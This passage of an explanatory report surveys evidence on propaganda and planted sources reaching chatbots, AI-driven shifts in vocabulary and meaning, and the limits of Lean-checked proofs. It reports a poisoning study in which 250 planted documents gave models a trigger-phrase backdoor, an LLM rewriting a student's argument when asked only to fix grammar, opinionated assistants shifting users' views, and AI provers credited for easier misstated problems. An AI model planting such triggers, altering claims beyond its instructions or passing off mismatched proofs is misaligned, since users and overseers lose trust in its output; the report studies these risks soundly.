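A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, running the full set on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used it to support the claim.

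How often the chatbots cited the network depended heavily on the question. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that the press had widely debunked, and five matched details found only in the network's own stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Answers to NewsGuard's questions contained 14 of the 34 citations, answers to the narrow questions contained the other 20, and answers about the widely debunked claims contained none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when a question falls into a data void, where there is little else to find, and not because grooming has worked.

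The two teams also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the claim. They object that NewsGuard grouped these answers with ones that flagged the claim as disinformation, and that it did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules. Their own rule was lenient, since it passed about ten answers that presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". But counting those as failures would raise their failure rate only to 7 or 8%.

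Attackers can also plant material in data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the network isn't doing this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same subject. An attacker who deliberately chose neglected topics could expect to change AI answers more often.

### The 2026 tests

Four further tests in 2026 gave results ranging from under 10% to about 70%. In the first, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard on 15 newer false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked six chatbots one neutral question about each story and one worded as if the story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. An answer passed only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct.

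Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, describes a study in which the think tank Demos put 50 lurid claims to five models in English, German and French. The claims came from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. OpenAI replied that it had already retired the model Demos used, so at least one of the five was out of date.

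To look for the worst case, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) is by far the largest test. It collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models, using 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine.

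| Test | What counted against the AI system | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GDI | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeating a false story | 33% |
| NPR | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | Endorsing the claim or treating it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Agreeing with a propaganda narrative | Under 10% |
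| Alyukov and colleagues | Confirming a false claim | 5% |

Much of the spread comes from the middle column, which shows how often a system flagged or contradicted a claim when repeating it. In GDI's test, Claude did so 60% of the time and Mistral 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. Asking the same question again could change the answer. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence to a plain yes.

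The rest of the spread depends largely on how well other sources cover the topic. Suppose an assistant presents a planted claim as true in 5% of answers on well-covered topics and 30% of answers on data voids. If one question in twenty is about a data void, the overall rate is about 6%. If four in five are, as might happen in a narrow specialty, the rate rises to 25%. The war in Ukraine is one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world, so the reassuring average that Greene and Shapiro found may be a poor guide to the rate in a field of a hundred people.

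Whether an assistant adds risk also depends on what members would use otherwise. In NPR's test, chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary results. Switching to a good chatbot might therefore reduce the risk for a member who would have searched the web and read the first few links, but not for one who would have asked a colleague.

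### What gets in through training

These tests mostly concern retrieval. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that outside text can also shape a model during training. The researchers found state-coordinated media in public collections of training text, ran training experiments and then tested commercial models. The commercial models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls its own press can influence models this way without intending to.

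Some changes to a model's output require very little planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a fixed number of planted documents. With 250 of them, every model learned to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents worked on the largest model even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and they made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

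Making a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase is very different from changing what it says about a concept. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and did not establish whether the effect survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Today's leading models are also far larger than the largest one tested, which had 13 billion parameters. The meaning of an established term should be harder to alter than the response to a trigger phrase, because the model has also learned from many ordinary uses of the term. A new term in a specialty may have only a few dozen such uses, so it has much less protection.

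### An invented disease

To test what happens to a term with no ordinary uses, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania, supposedly a discolouration of the eyelids from too much screen time, and mentioned it in a few blog posts and preprints. The preprints contained many warnings that the work was fake. Their lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

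Several popular chatbots nevertheless began to suggest the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when a user described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania after the user had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some filter to catch the preprints and was surprised that they got through.

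A peer-reviewed journal then published a paper that cited one of the preprints and described the fictitious disease bixonimania as an emerging condition. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the paper made chatbots treat the disease as more established.

The experiment shows that planted sources can change what chatbots answer, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show whether the chatbots learned the word in training or found it by searching. Patients, specialists and textbooks would contradict a false description of a real disease, but nobody had heard of bixonimania, so nobody had written that it doesn't exist.

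### AI systems as one another's sources

Sources can also mislead an assistant without anyone planting them. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, produces with AI. In tests by the Guardian, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited it on several specific and contentious subjects, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. These included the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and the work of Richard Evans, a historian who gave evidence against a Holocaust denier. A user may mistake such a citation for independent confirmation when one language model is repeating text that another generated.

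AI-written reference works are likely to be least reliable on subjects that few other sources cover. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia pages from memory. They warn that the pages may contain fabrications, that nobody has audited most of them, and that near-perfect benchmark scores do not mean a model has reliable knowledge of obscure topics. A search on an obscure topic may find only the AI-written entry.

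Another worry is model collapse, which can occur when models are trained on machine-generated text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each model learns from the previous model's output, rare material disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original text. Suppose a specialist sense accounts for 1% of a word's uses. The probability that a random sample of 100 uses will miss it completely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a model that learns only from that sample can't reproduce the sense. The main reply is that developers keep the old text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that collapse did not occur when they added each generation's output to the human text instead of replacing the human text. In their simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but stays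 below about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulate. Developers can also filter out poor machine text. But these measures help less when a field's members have stopped writing in public, because old text doesn't contain the field's new terms.

### What source weighting can fix

AI companies can respond by excluding known bad sites and giving priority to more reliable ones. This works well against a known network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Pravda domains from its training text. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* reports an experiment in which adding two of the company's own datasets "completely eliminated" false claims from a model's answers. NewsGuard has an interest in that result, and it tested claims from Russian operations that it already knew about.

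Weighting cannot make up for a shortage of good sources. If a new technical term has five good pages and twenty planted ones, an assistant that reads ten at random will read about eight planted pages. Even if it ranks every good page first, five of the ten will be planted. For a topic with a thousand good pages and twenty planted ones, perfect ranking would keep out every planted page, and a random choice of ten would include one only about one time in five. When good sources are scarce, the assistant could read fewer pages or tell the user how thin the evidence is. Claude did the latter in its answer about Volnoye, when it said that every report it had found came from Russian state media.

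GDI's test of an exclusion list suggests the same thing. With 191 sites on the list, the number of Claude's answers that drew on those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim did not fall (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but 34 answers are too few to show a modest effect.

Publishing more accurate pages would help. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training text. But professional fact-checkers cover wars and elections, and hardly any of them could judge a dispute over a new technical term. Specialists would have to write the corrections themselves, and an assistant would have to give their forum or personal site more weight than its few visitors and plain design suggest. A system that simply favours peer-reviewed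 journals would rank such a site lower and might put the paper on bixonimania at the top.

All these tests used claims that researchers had already identified as false or contested, so they provide little evidence about planted definitions. Weighting sources helps even less with redefinition. If many respectable papers call a result "robust" after a single test, an assistant with excellent sources will find those papers, report them accurately and tell a newcomer that one test is enough to call a result robust.

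## Whether AI use shifts a community's words and meanings

AI use could change which words a community uses or what those words apply to, and researchers need to distinguish the two. Suppose a field calls a result "robust" only if it passes three tests. If authors began to write "resilient" for those results instead, their vocabulary would change, but nobody would be misled for long. Authors might also pick up from AI tools the habit of calling a result "robust" after a single test. If that became common, the same word would apply to different results. A word count would detect the switch to "resilient" at once but could miss the dropped tests completely.

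### Different words in writing

AI use has changed which words people write, though how large the change seems depends on the vocabulary it is compared with. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) searched 2.5 million full papers for words whose frequency shifted after LLMs arrived. It started from 14,484 common English words and found that LLMs had affected slightly over a thousand of them, or about 7%. It calls this negligible compared with the dozens of millions of different words in the papers, but most of those are presumably names, codes and other rare strings.

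The change extends beyond science and English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that chatbots overuse words for similar ideas, such as "emphasize" and "innovative", in very different languages. In most of the languages, these words became more common in news writing after ChatGPT's release, while comparable words did not.

The spread of words that LLMs overuse varies widely between communities. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked 56 such words across 170 question-and-answer sites. Overall, their use rose about 14% above the earlier trend. It rose about 29% on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and did not change on the third where they edited most. The same pattern appears among answers that nobody edited, so editing itself may not be the reason. Sites whose members revise their own answers may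 simply have fewer members who use AI.

Measures of style are also easy to get wrong. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) corrects its author's earlier report that AI narrowed conservative speech more than progressive speech. The effect disappeared with a measure that doesn't depend on the length of comments.

### Different words in speech

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studies speech because written text can't show whether people have absorbed an LLM's words or pasted them in. The current version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts up to April 2026, after filtering for unscripted conversation.

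Researchers estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13.

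Use of "delve" later fell to about 15% below the estimate, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" because they associated it with AI, and that OpenAI's newer models also used it less. If so, "delve" became the opposite of a membership marker, because it makes readers doubt the writer.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, found a shift in the same direction. It compared 11 million words of science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with as many from after it. Twenty words that LLMs overuse became about 23% more frequent on average, while their synonyms became about 3% more frequent. The change varied by word, with "surpass" more than doubling and "crucial" falling by a quarter.

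Yakura and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly in an experiment where 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

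People can therefore pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without realising it. But a participant who switched from "cup" to "mug" was still describing the same object, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether meanings change.

### Meaning as the company a word keeps

To look for changes of meaning in large collections of text, researchers usually represent each word by a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Suppose that in January "robust" appears twice as often near "replicated" as near "novel", and that in February it is the other way round. A very simple vector for the word would be (2, 1) in January and (1, 2) in February. The usual measure of how far the word has moved is the cosine distance,

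1 − (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.2

where √5 is the length of each vector. A word that keeps the same company has a distance of 0. Real vectors often have a hundred numbers or more, which a program adjusts until words with similar surroundings have similar vectors.

The method records the contexts in which a word appears, which are only a clue to what the word applies to. The vector for "robust" would not move if researchers used the word in exactly the same sentences but ran one test instead of three, and it could move if the field took up a new topic while everybody still ran three tests. A change in how common a word is may also look like a change in its meaning, which matters here because LLMs have certainly changed how common some words are. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) recounts that researchers proposed statistical laws of meaning change in 2016, and that others argued a year later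 that the laws might be artefacts of the method.

The most direct evidence on word meanings in a research field comes from *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026). Miletić and Falk compared about 20,000 papers on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to 2024. "Ensure" had narrowed towards "guarantee", usually in sentences about the quality of a piece of work, and "utilize" had broadened from "use to the fullest" to "use".

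These are shifts in proportion, since 44% of the sentences in the group illustrating the newer use of "utilize" still came from the earlier papers.

Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 older passages to see which words an LLM adds or removes. These words overlapped with those whose frequency had changed most in the real papers, but almost entirely in general language. The frequency of technical terms changed mainly because the field's focus shifted, as when "embedding" became less common and "prompt" more common. The comparison measured only word frequency, so it does not establish that LLMs caused the new uses of "ensure" and "utilize". It does suggest that in those years LLMs mostly changed a field's general language rather than its technical terms.

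### A forum of AI agents

Researchers have also measured drift on MoltBook, a forum with no human members and more than 170,000 registered AI agents. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared MoltBook's first eight weeks with PTT, a long-established Taiwanese forum, and with eight weeks of posts from eight Reddit forums.

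For each platform, they trained word vectors on all the text, then continued the training separately on each week's text (each month's for PTT). Every period started from the same vectors, so they could compare one period with the next. They measured drift as the cosine distance between a word's vectors in neighbouring periods, averaged over thousands of words.

| Community | Average drift | How far one period's drift predicts the next |
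|---|---|---|
| MoltBook (AI agents) | 0.2255 | 0.167 |
| Reddit (people) | 0.120 | 0.313 |
| PTT (people) | 0.1113 | 0.622 |

An average word on MoltBook thus moved slightly further in a week than "robust" did in the example above.

Semantic entrenchment is the process by which repeated use settles a word's meaning in a community. An entrenched word can still change, but earlier usage limits how. Lin and colleagues tested for this by correlating a word's drift in one period with its drift in the next (last column of the table). On MoltBook, shuffling the order of the weeks gave much the same correlation, so the order carried no information. The title therefore means that words stay in use on MoltBook without their meanings settling.

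Lin and colleagues give the example of "crustafarian", a follower of a religion that the agents invented. More than 521 agents adopted the word. At first, its nearest neighbours were terms from that religion, such as "tenets", but they later included general religious words such as "taoism". The researchers suggest that meanings don't settle because the models behind the agents learn nothing from what happens on the forum.

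MoltBook's drift was about double PTT's, but the difference may be partly noise. When Lin and colleagues randomised the time periods, a drift of 0.1007 remained on MoltBook but only 0.0168 on PTT. Subtracting these amounts leaves about 0.125 for MoltBook and 0.095 for PTT, a much smaller gap, although such distances can't strictly be subtracted. MoltBook was also brand new, and any new forum may show high drift. A young Reddit forum, r/vibecoding, had a drift of 0.461 in its first eight weeks, twice MoltBook's, though Lin and colleagues set that figure aside because the forum was growing fast.

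The evidence on entrenchment is even weaker. For r/vibecoding the correlation was only 0.082, lower than MoltBook's, though shuffling the weeks did change the result there. When Lin and colleagues cut a year of Reddit data into stretches as short as MoltBook's, Reddit's average fell to 0.021. Eight weeks may be too short to tell whether a community's words are settling. Results from a forum without people also don't show whether agents would unsettle the vocabulary of a human forum they joined.

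### Where people draw the line

Psychologists can test meaning more directly by asking people which cases a word covers. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge whether dots were blue, faces were threatening and requests were unethical. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to count harmless ones as unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned participants and paid them to resist it.

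No AI was involved, but a flood of machine-written text could create the same conditions. If one-test papers were submitted in large numbers and papers with all three tests became rare, referees might start to count two-test results as robust without deciding to.

Later experiments make this less certain. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a well-known opposite effect, in which people searching for something rare become stricter about what counts and miss more of it. Which effect occurs seems to depend on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin lesions, people who learned after each image whether they were right became stricter when disease was rare. People who got no feedback showed at most a weak tendency to become less strict. A research field gets similar feedback when it repeats its experiments.

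An AI system's judgements can also change where people draw the line between categories. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, researchers showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy. Participants then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. They changed their own answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and hardly ever when it agreed. Interacting with the AI also made participants' own judgements more biased.

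This comes close to showing a change of meaning, because people came to apply "sad" to different cases. But they may have seen the faces differently without changing what they meant by the word. They also received the AI's judgments on 300 sets in a row, far more than a researcher would normally ask for on a single term.

### Edits that change the claim

AI tools can also change what a text claims while its author believes the tools are only tidying or shortening it. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee reported that chatbots' summaries of scientific papers often state the findings more broadly than the papers do. For example, a result about adults with mild asthma might become a result about asthma in general. Readers who rely on such summaries could learn to call a treatment "effective" on weaker grounds than the researchers who studied it would.

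In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs edit 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, which reversed the student's premise. The LLMs' edits moved essays in a common direction whichever company's model did the editing, while students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

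The models had also received an expert's comments on each draft. Some of those comments concerned the argument, so the models may have been following advice as well as overstepping the instruction. A tool given only the draft might change it less.

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, 21% of which a detection company had classified as AI-generated. The clarity and significance of the research carried less weight in those reviews, and their scores were one point higher on average. If referees increasingly take their verdicts from an LLM, people in that field could come to call different papers "strong". Reviewers who rely on an LLM may already have been more generous or less careful, so the comparison does not isolate the tool's effect.

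### Assistants that shift opinions

A writing assistant can influence its user's views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side.

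In two experiments with 2,582 participants, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted participants' attitudes (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who used none of the suggestions, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Three-quarters of participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

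Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had much less effect on views of basic income, but it seldom had a chance to raise the subject. Here the researchers set the topic, and the assistant offered its view while people were working out what to say. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people writing with such an assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones on the screen.

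An author who has to state what "robust" requires might likewise accept an assistant's wording instead of recalling the field's three tests. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because they measured participants' opinions about policies, not their understanding of what any word applies to.

### A vocabulary that came from chatbots

In 2025 some people adopted a vocabulary that seems to have started with chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read through hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and described "Spiral Personas", characters that a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, took on in conversation. Users then posted these characters' messages online. Cases were rare before 2025 and multiplied in April of that year.

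Users and personas shared a set of terms. A human and a persona together were called a "dyad", the human was often called a "Flamebearer", and a "seed" was a prompt for calling up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Some of the terms already had other meanings. "Recursion", which in computing means a procedure that calls itself, meant roughly the same as "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth. Lopez also complains that some personas "co-opted" the term "alignment".

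The main themes seem to have come up separately in many conversations. Lopez mentions users who were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. But the symbols users shared did not always have a clear meaning. When Lopez asked several LLMs to translate a message written in emojis and other signs, most of the translations had a similar vague theme of freedom and connection but differed in the details, and one LLM found no meaning.

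Moderators of ordinary forums quickly shut these posts down, and the users set up their own forums. That probably kept the new use of "recursion" away from most programmers. Lopez looked for striking cases and had no comparison group, so the post shows that such a vocabulary can spread from chatbots to people, but not how often it does.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas extended the comparison with parasites, arguing that a pattern of ideas is the thing that reproduces, in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A sincere, friendly persona could therefore still help spread a harmful pattern. Douglas expected behaviour that helps the pattern spread, such as passing on seeds, to outlast decoration such as spirals and alchemical signs. He also expected distinct strains to develop within about a year, such as one suited to Reddit and another to Discord,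 and said it would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that calling the personas parasites leaves out what the users believed. The commenter argued that someone who thinks a sentient being needs help has an ordinary reason to pass on its messages, much as Christians have a reason to distribute the Bible. Lopez replied that users' good motives don't make a persona any less parasitic, and that many users were also drawn in because the AI made them feel important.

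A commenter on Douglas's post argued that new cases had largely stopped once GPT-4o was gone. That would suggest the vocabulary depended on one model's tendencies and could not keep spreading by itself. The risk to a community's language would then depend mainly on how many of its members use the same model, and a company could introduce or remove words by updating that model.

### Deliberate redefinition

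None of these studies documents a deliberate, covert redefinition of a real community's term. The personas' use of "alignment" comes closest, but it happened in public posts, and there is no sign that it changed how AI researchers use the word. There is also no documented case of ordinary AI use changing what a technical term applies to in a research field. The nearest examples, "ensure" and "utilize", are not technical terms.

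This is only weak evidence that such changes don't happen. Most of the studies count words or track which words appear near them, and both methods can miss a change in what a word applies to. The experiments that asked people to sort borderline cases used material such as dots, faces and medical images, and none tested a field's members before and after they began to work with an AI assistant.

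## Whether formal languages keep meanings fixed

Mathematicians seem better protected than most communities against shifts of meaning, because they can write a definition in full and have a program check everything that follows from it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use proof checkers such as Lean.

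AI systems now write many of these proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had also been working on one, noted in *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, that Anthropic's proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise. The proof has 13 million lines of code, far more than anyone will read.

### What Lean checks

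A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A core program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions and from axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Unlike a forum's moderators, who tire, the kernel rejects a thousand bad proofs as reliably as ten.

The kernel itself can contain mistakes. Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let an invalid proof through, and may have others. But this is the smaller worry, because people can check the same proof with a second checker written by someone else.

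A proof assistant's kernel cannot test whether a definition means what readers think it means. Suppose a file defines "even" as divisible by 4 and then proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof is valid, because the sum of two multiples of 4 is a multiple of 4. Someone who reads only the theorem will think it is about numbers divisible by 2.

Anyone who tried to prove that every whole number is either even or one more than an even number would discover the slip, because under the wrong definition 6 is neither. Similarly, if somebody changed the definition of "prime" to include 1, the theorem that every number has only one prime factorisation would fail (6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3), and its old proof would stop working. No proof failed when researchers in the imaginary field dropped two of the three tests for "robust". A formal term is therefore hard to redefine unnoticed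 when thousands of theorems depend on it, but a new term with only two or three theorems has much less protection.

### Two questions about a checked proof

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) asks how a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could give a reader reason to believe the theorem. Pollack divides the problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the proof follows the rules. A machine can check this, and a sceptic needs to trust only the checking program, which is simple and much shorter than the proof. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what its author claims. Because that claim is in ordinary language, a machine can't settle the question.

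To answer the second question, a reader has to read the statement, any assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions, but doesn't need to read the rest of the proof. Pollack thought this was no harder than understanding the statement of a theorem in a journal.

The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to this theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The meaning of Axiom's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and he says the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's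 system proved it.

A successful proof rules out a theorem statement that is too strong, but the statement could still be too weak. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the kernel would accept no proof of it. But if one entry were defined so loosely that every group fitted it, the theorem would be true and worthless.

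Pollack also points out that readers see only the text a system displays, while the checker works on an internal version of the formula. Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, turned this into a test that a system passes if it can correctly read back any formula it displays. Suppose a file makes the system display "≤" as "=". A user proves that 1 ≤ 2, and the screen shows "1 = 2". The proof is still correct, but if the user types the displayed text back in, the system will read it as an equation instead of the inequality that was proved.

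Real systems have had such problems. On a mailing list for users of the proof assistant Isabelle, Kubota describes how Wiedijk put another system, HOL Light, "on the rack". Kubota also points to a 2016 paper by Mark Adams on how a third system, HOL Zero, deals with the problem. A file that also changed how the system reads "=" would still pass the test. Pollack proposes that each system have an official notation with simple rules, whatever shortcuts its users prefer for everyday work.

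### A worthless proof of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 20 = 3 + 17). In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) built a deliberately misleading version that is easy to prove in Lean.

The trick depends on subtraction. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, so Lean gives 0 as the answer when somebody subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one. In ordinary arithmetic, "p + q = n" means the same as "(p + q) − n = 0". Someone might therefore state the conjecture for even numbers from 6 upwards as follows:

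for every even n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q with (p + q) − n = 0

Choosing p = q = 3 for every n proves this, because their sum is 6 and in Lean 6 − n is 0 for every n from 6 upwards. The proof is valid, but it does not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

Testing the condition on cases with known answers exposes the slip, provided they include the right ones.

| n | p and q | Do they add up to n? | (p + q) − n in Lean | Does the condition accept them? |
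|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 and 3 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 20 | 3 and 17 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 20 | 7 and 17 | No | 4 | No |
| 20 | 3 and 3 | No | 0 | Yes |

The first three rows look fine, and a tester who tried only pairs that should work would miss the problem. In the last row, the condition accepts a pair it should reject. Karazoupis checked the even numbers from 6 to 2,000,000 and found that (3, 3) was a false solution for every one except 6.

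Buzzard gives a less dangerous example, a Lean file stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles but can't be proved, so whoever wrote it will soon discover the mistake. The Goldbach mistake is harder to notice because the proof succeeds, which leaves no reason to check the statement again.

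### How often translations go wrong

AI systems now translate ordinary mathematics into formal languages, a task called autoformalisation. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model translated only about a quarter of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle. Today's models are much better, but the formal statements that researchers use as a reference also contain mistakes. In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues found that the formal and ordinary versions differed for more than half of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test for AI provers. Some AI systems had therefore earned credit for solving a different problem, often an easier one.

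Even a low error rate can add up. If an AI system gets 2% of definitions wrong, and a theorem depends on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

if the errors are independent. Some errors would make the theorem impossible to prove and so reveal themselves, but others would not.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code, and found that in about 38 of these cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume it does. Buzzard expects the remaining theorems to pass a proper check,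 but nobody had yet done a systematic one.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one in its argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and concludes that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This does not undermine the Lean theorem, which needs only a valid proof and a correct statement, but it means that the Lean check provides no support for the written argument, which is the version other mathematicians will learn from. The result's name can also mislead. Hales lists it as "forced blowup", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid, but a newcomer who hears only "blow-up" may assume there is no outside force.

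Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve it in general. Their result concerns the worst case, so it rules out a perfect translator but doesn't show how often a good one fails on ordinary papers.

Tools that look for mismatches, such as HumanLean, are beginning to appear. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that a test of HumanLean on nine papers found no errors. That sample is small enough that even if 28% of papers contained a mismatch, nine chosen at random would contain none about one time in 20.

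### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

If people write the statement themselves, an AI system cannot mistranslate it. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, supports this. A person puts the statement in a file called Challenge, and the AI system puts a proof in a file called Solution. According to Lean's page for the tool, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only axioms the person has allowed, and passes the kernel. Without the limit on axioms, a prover could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

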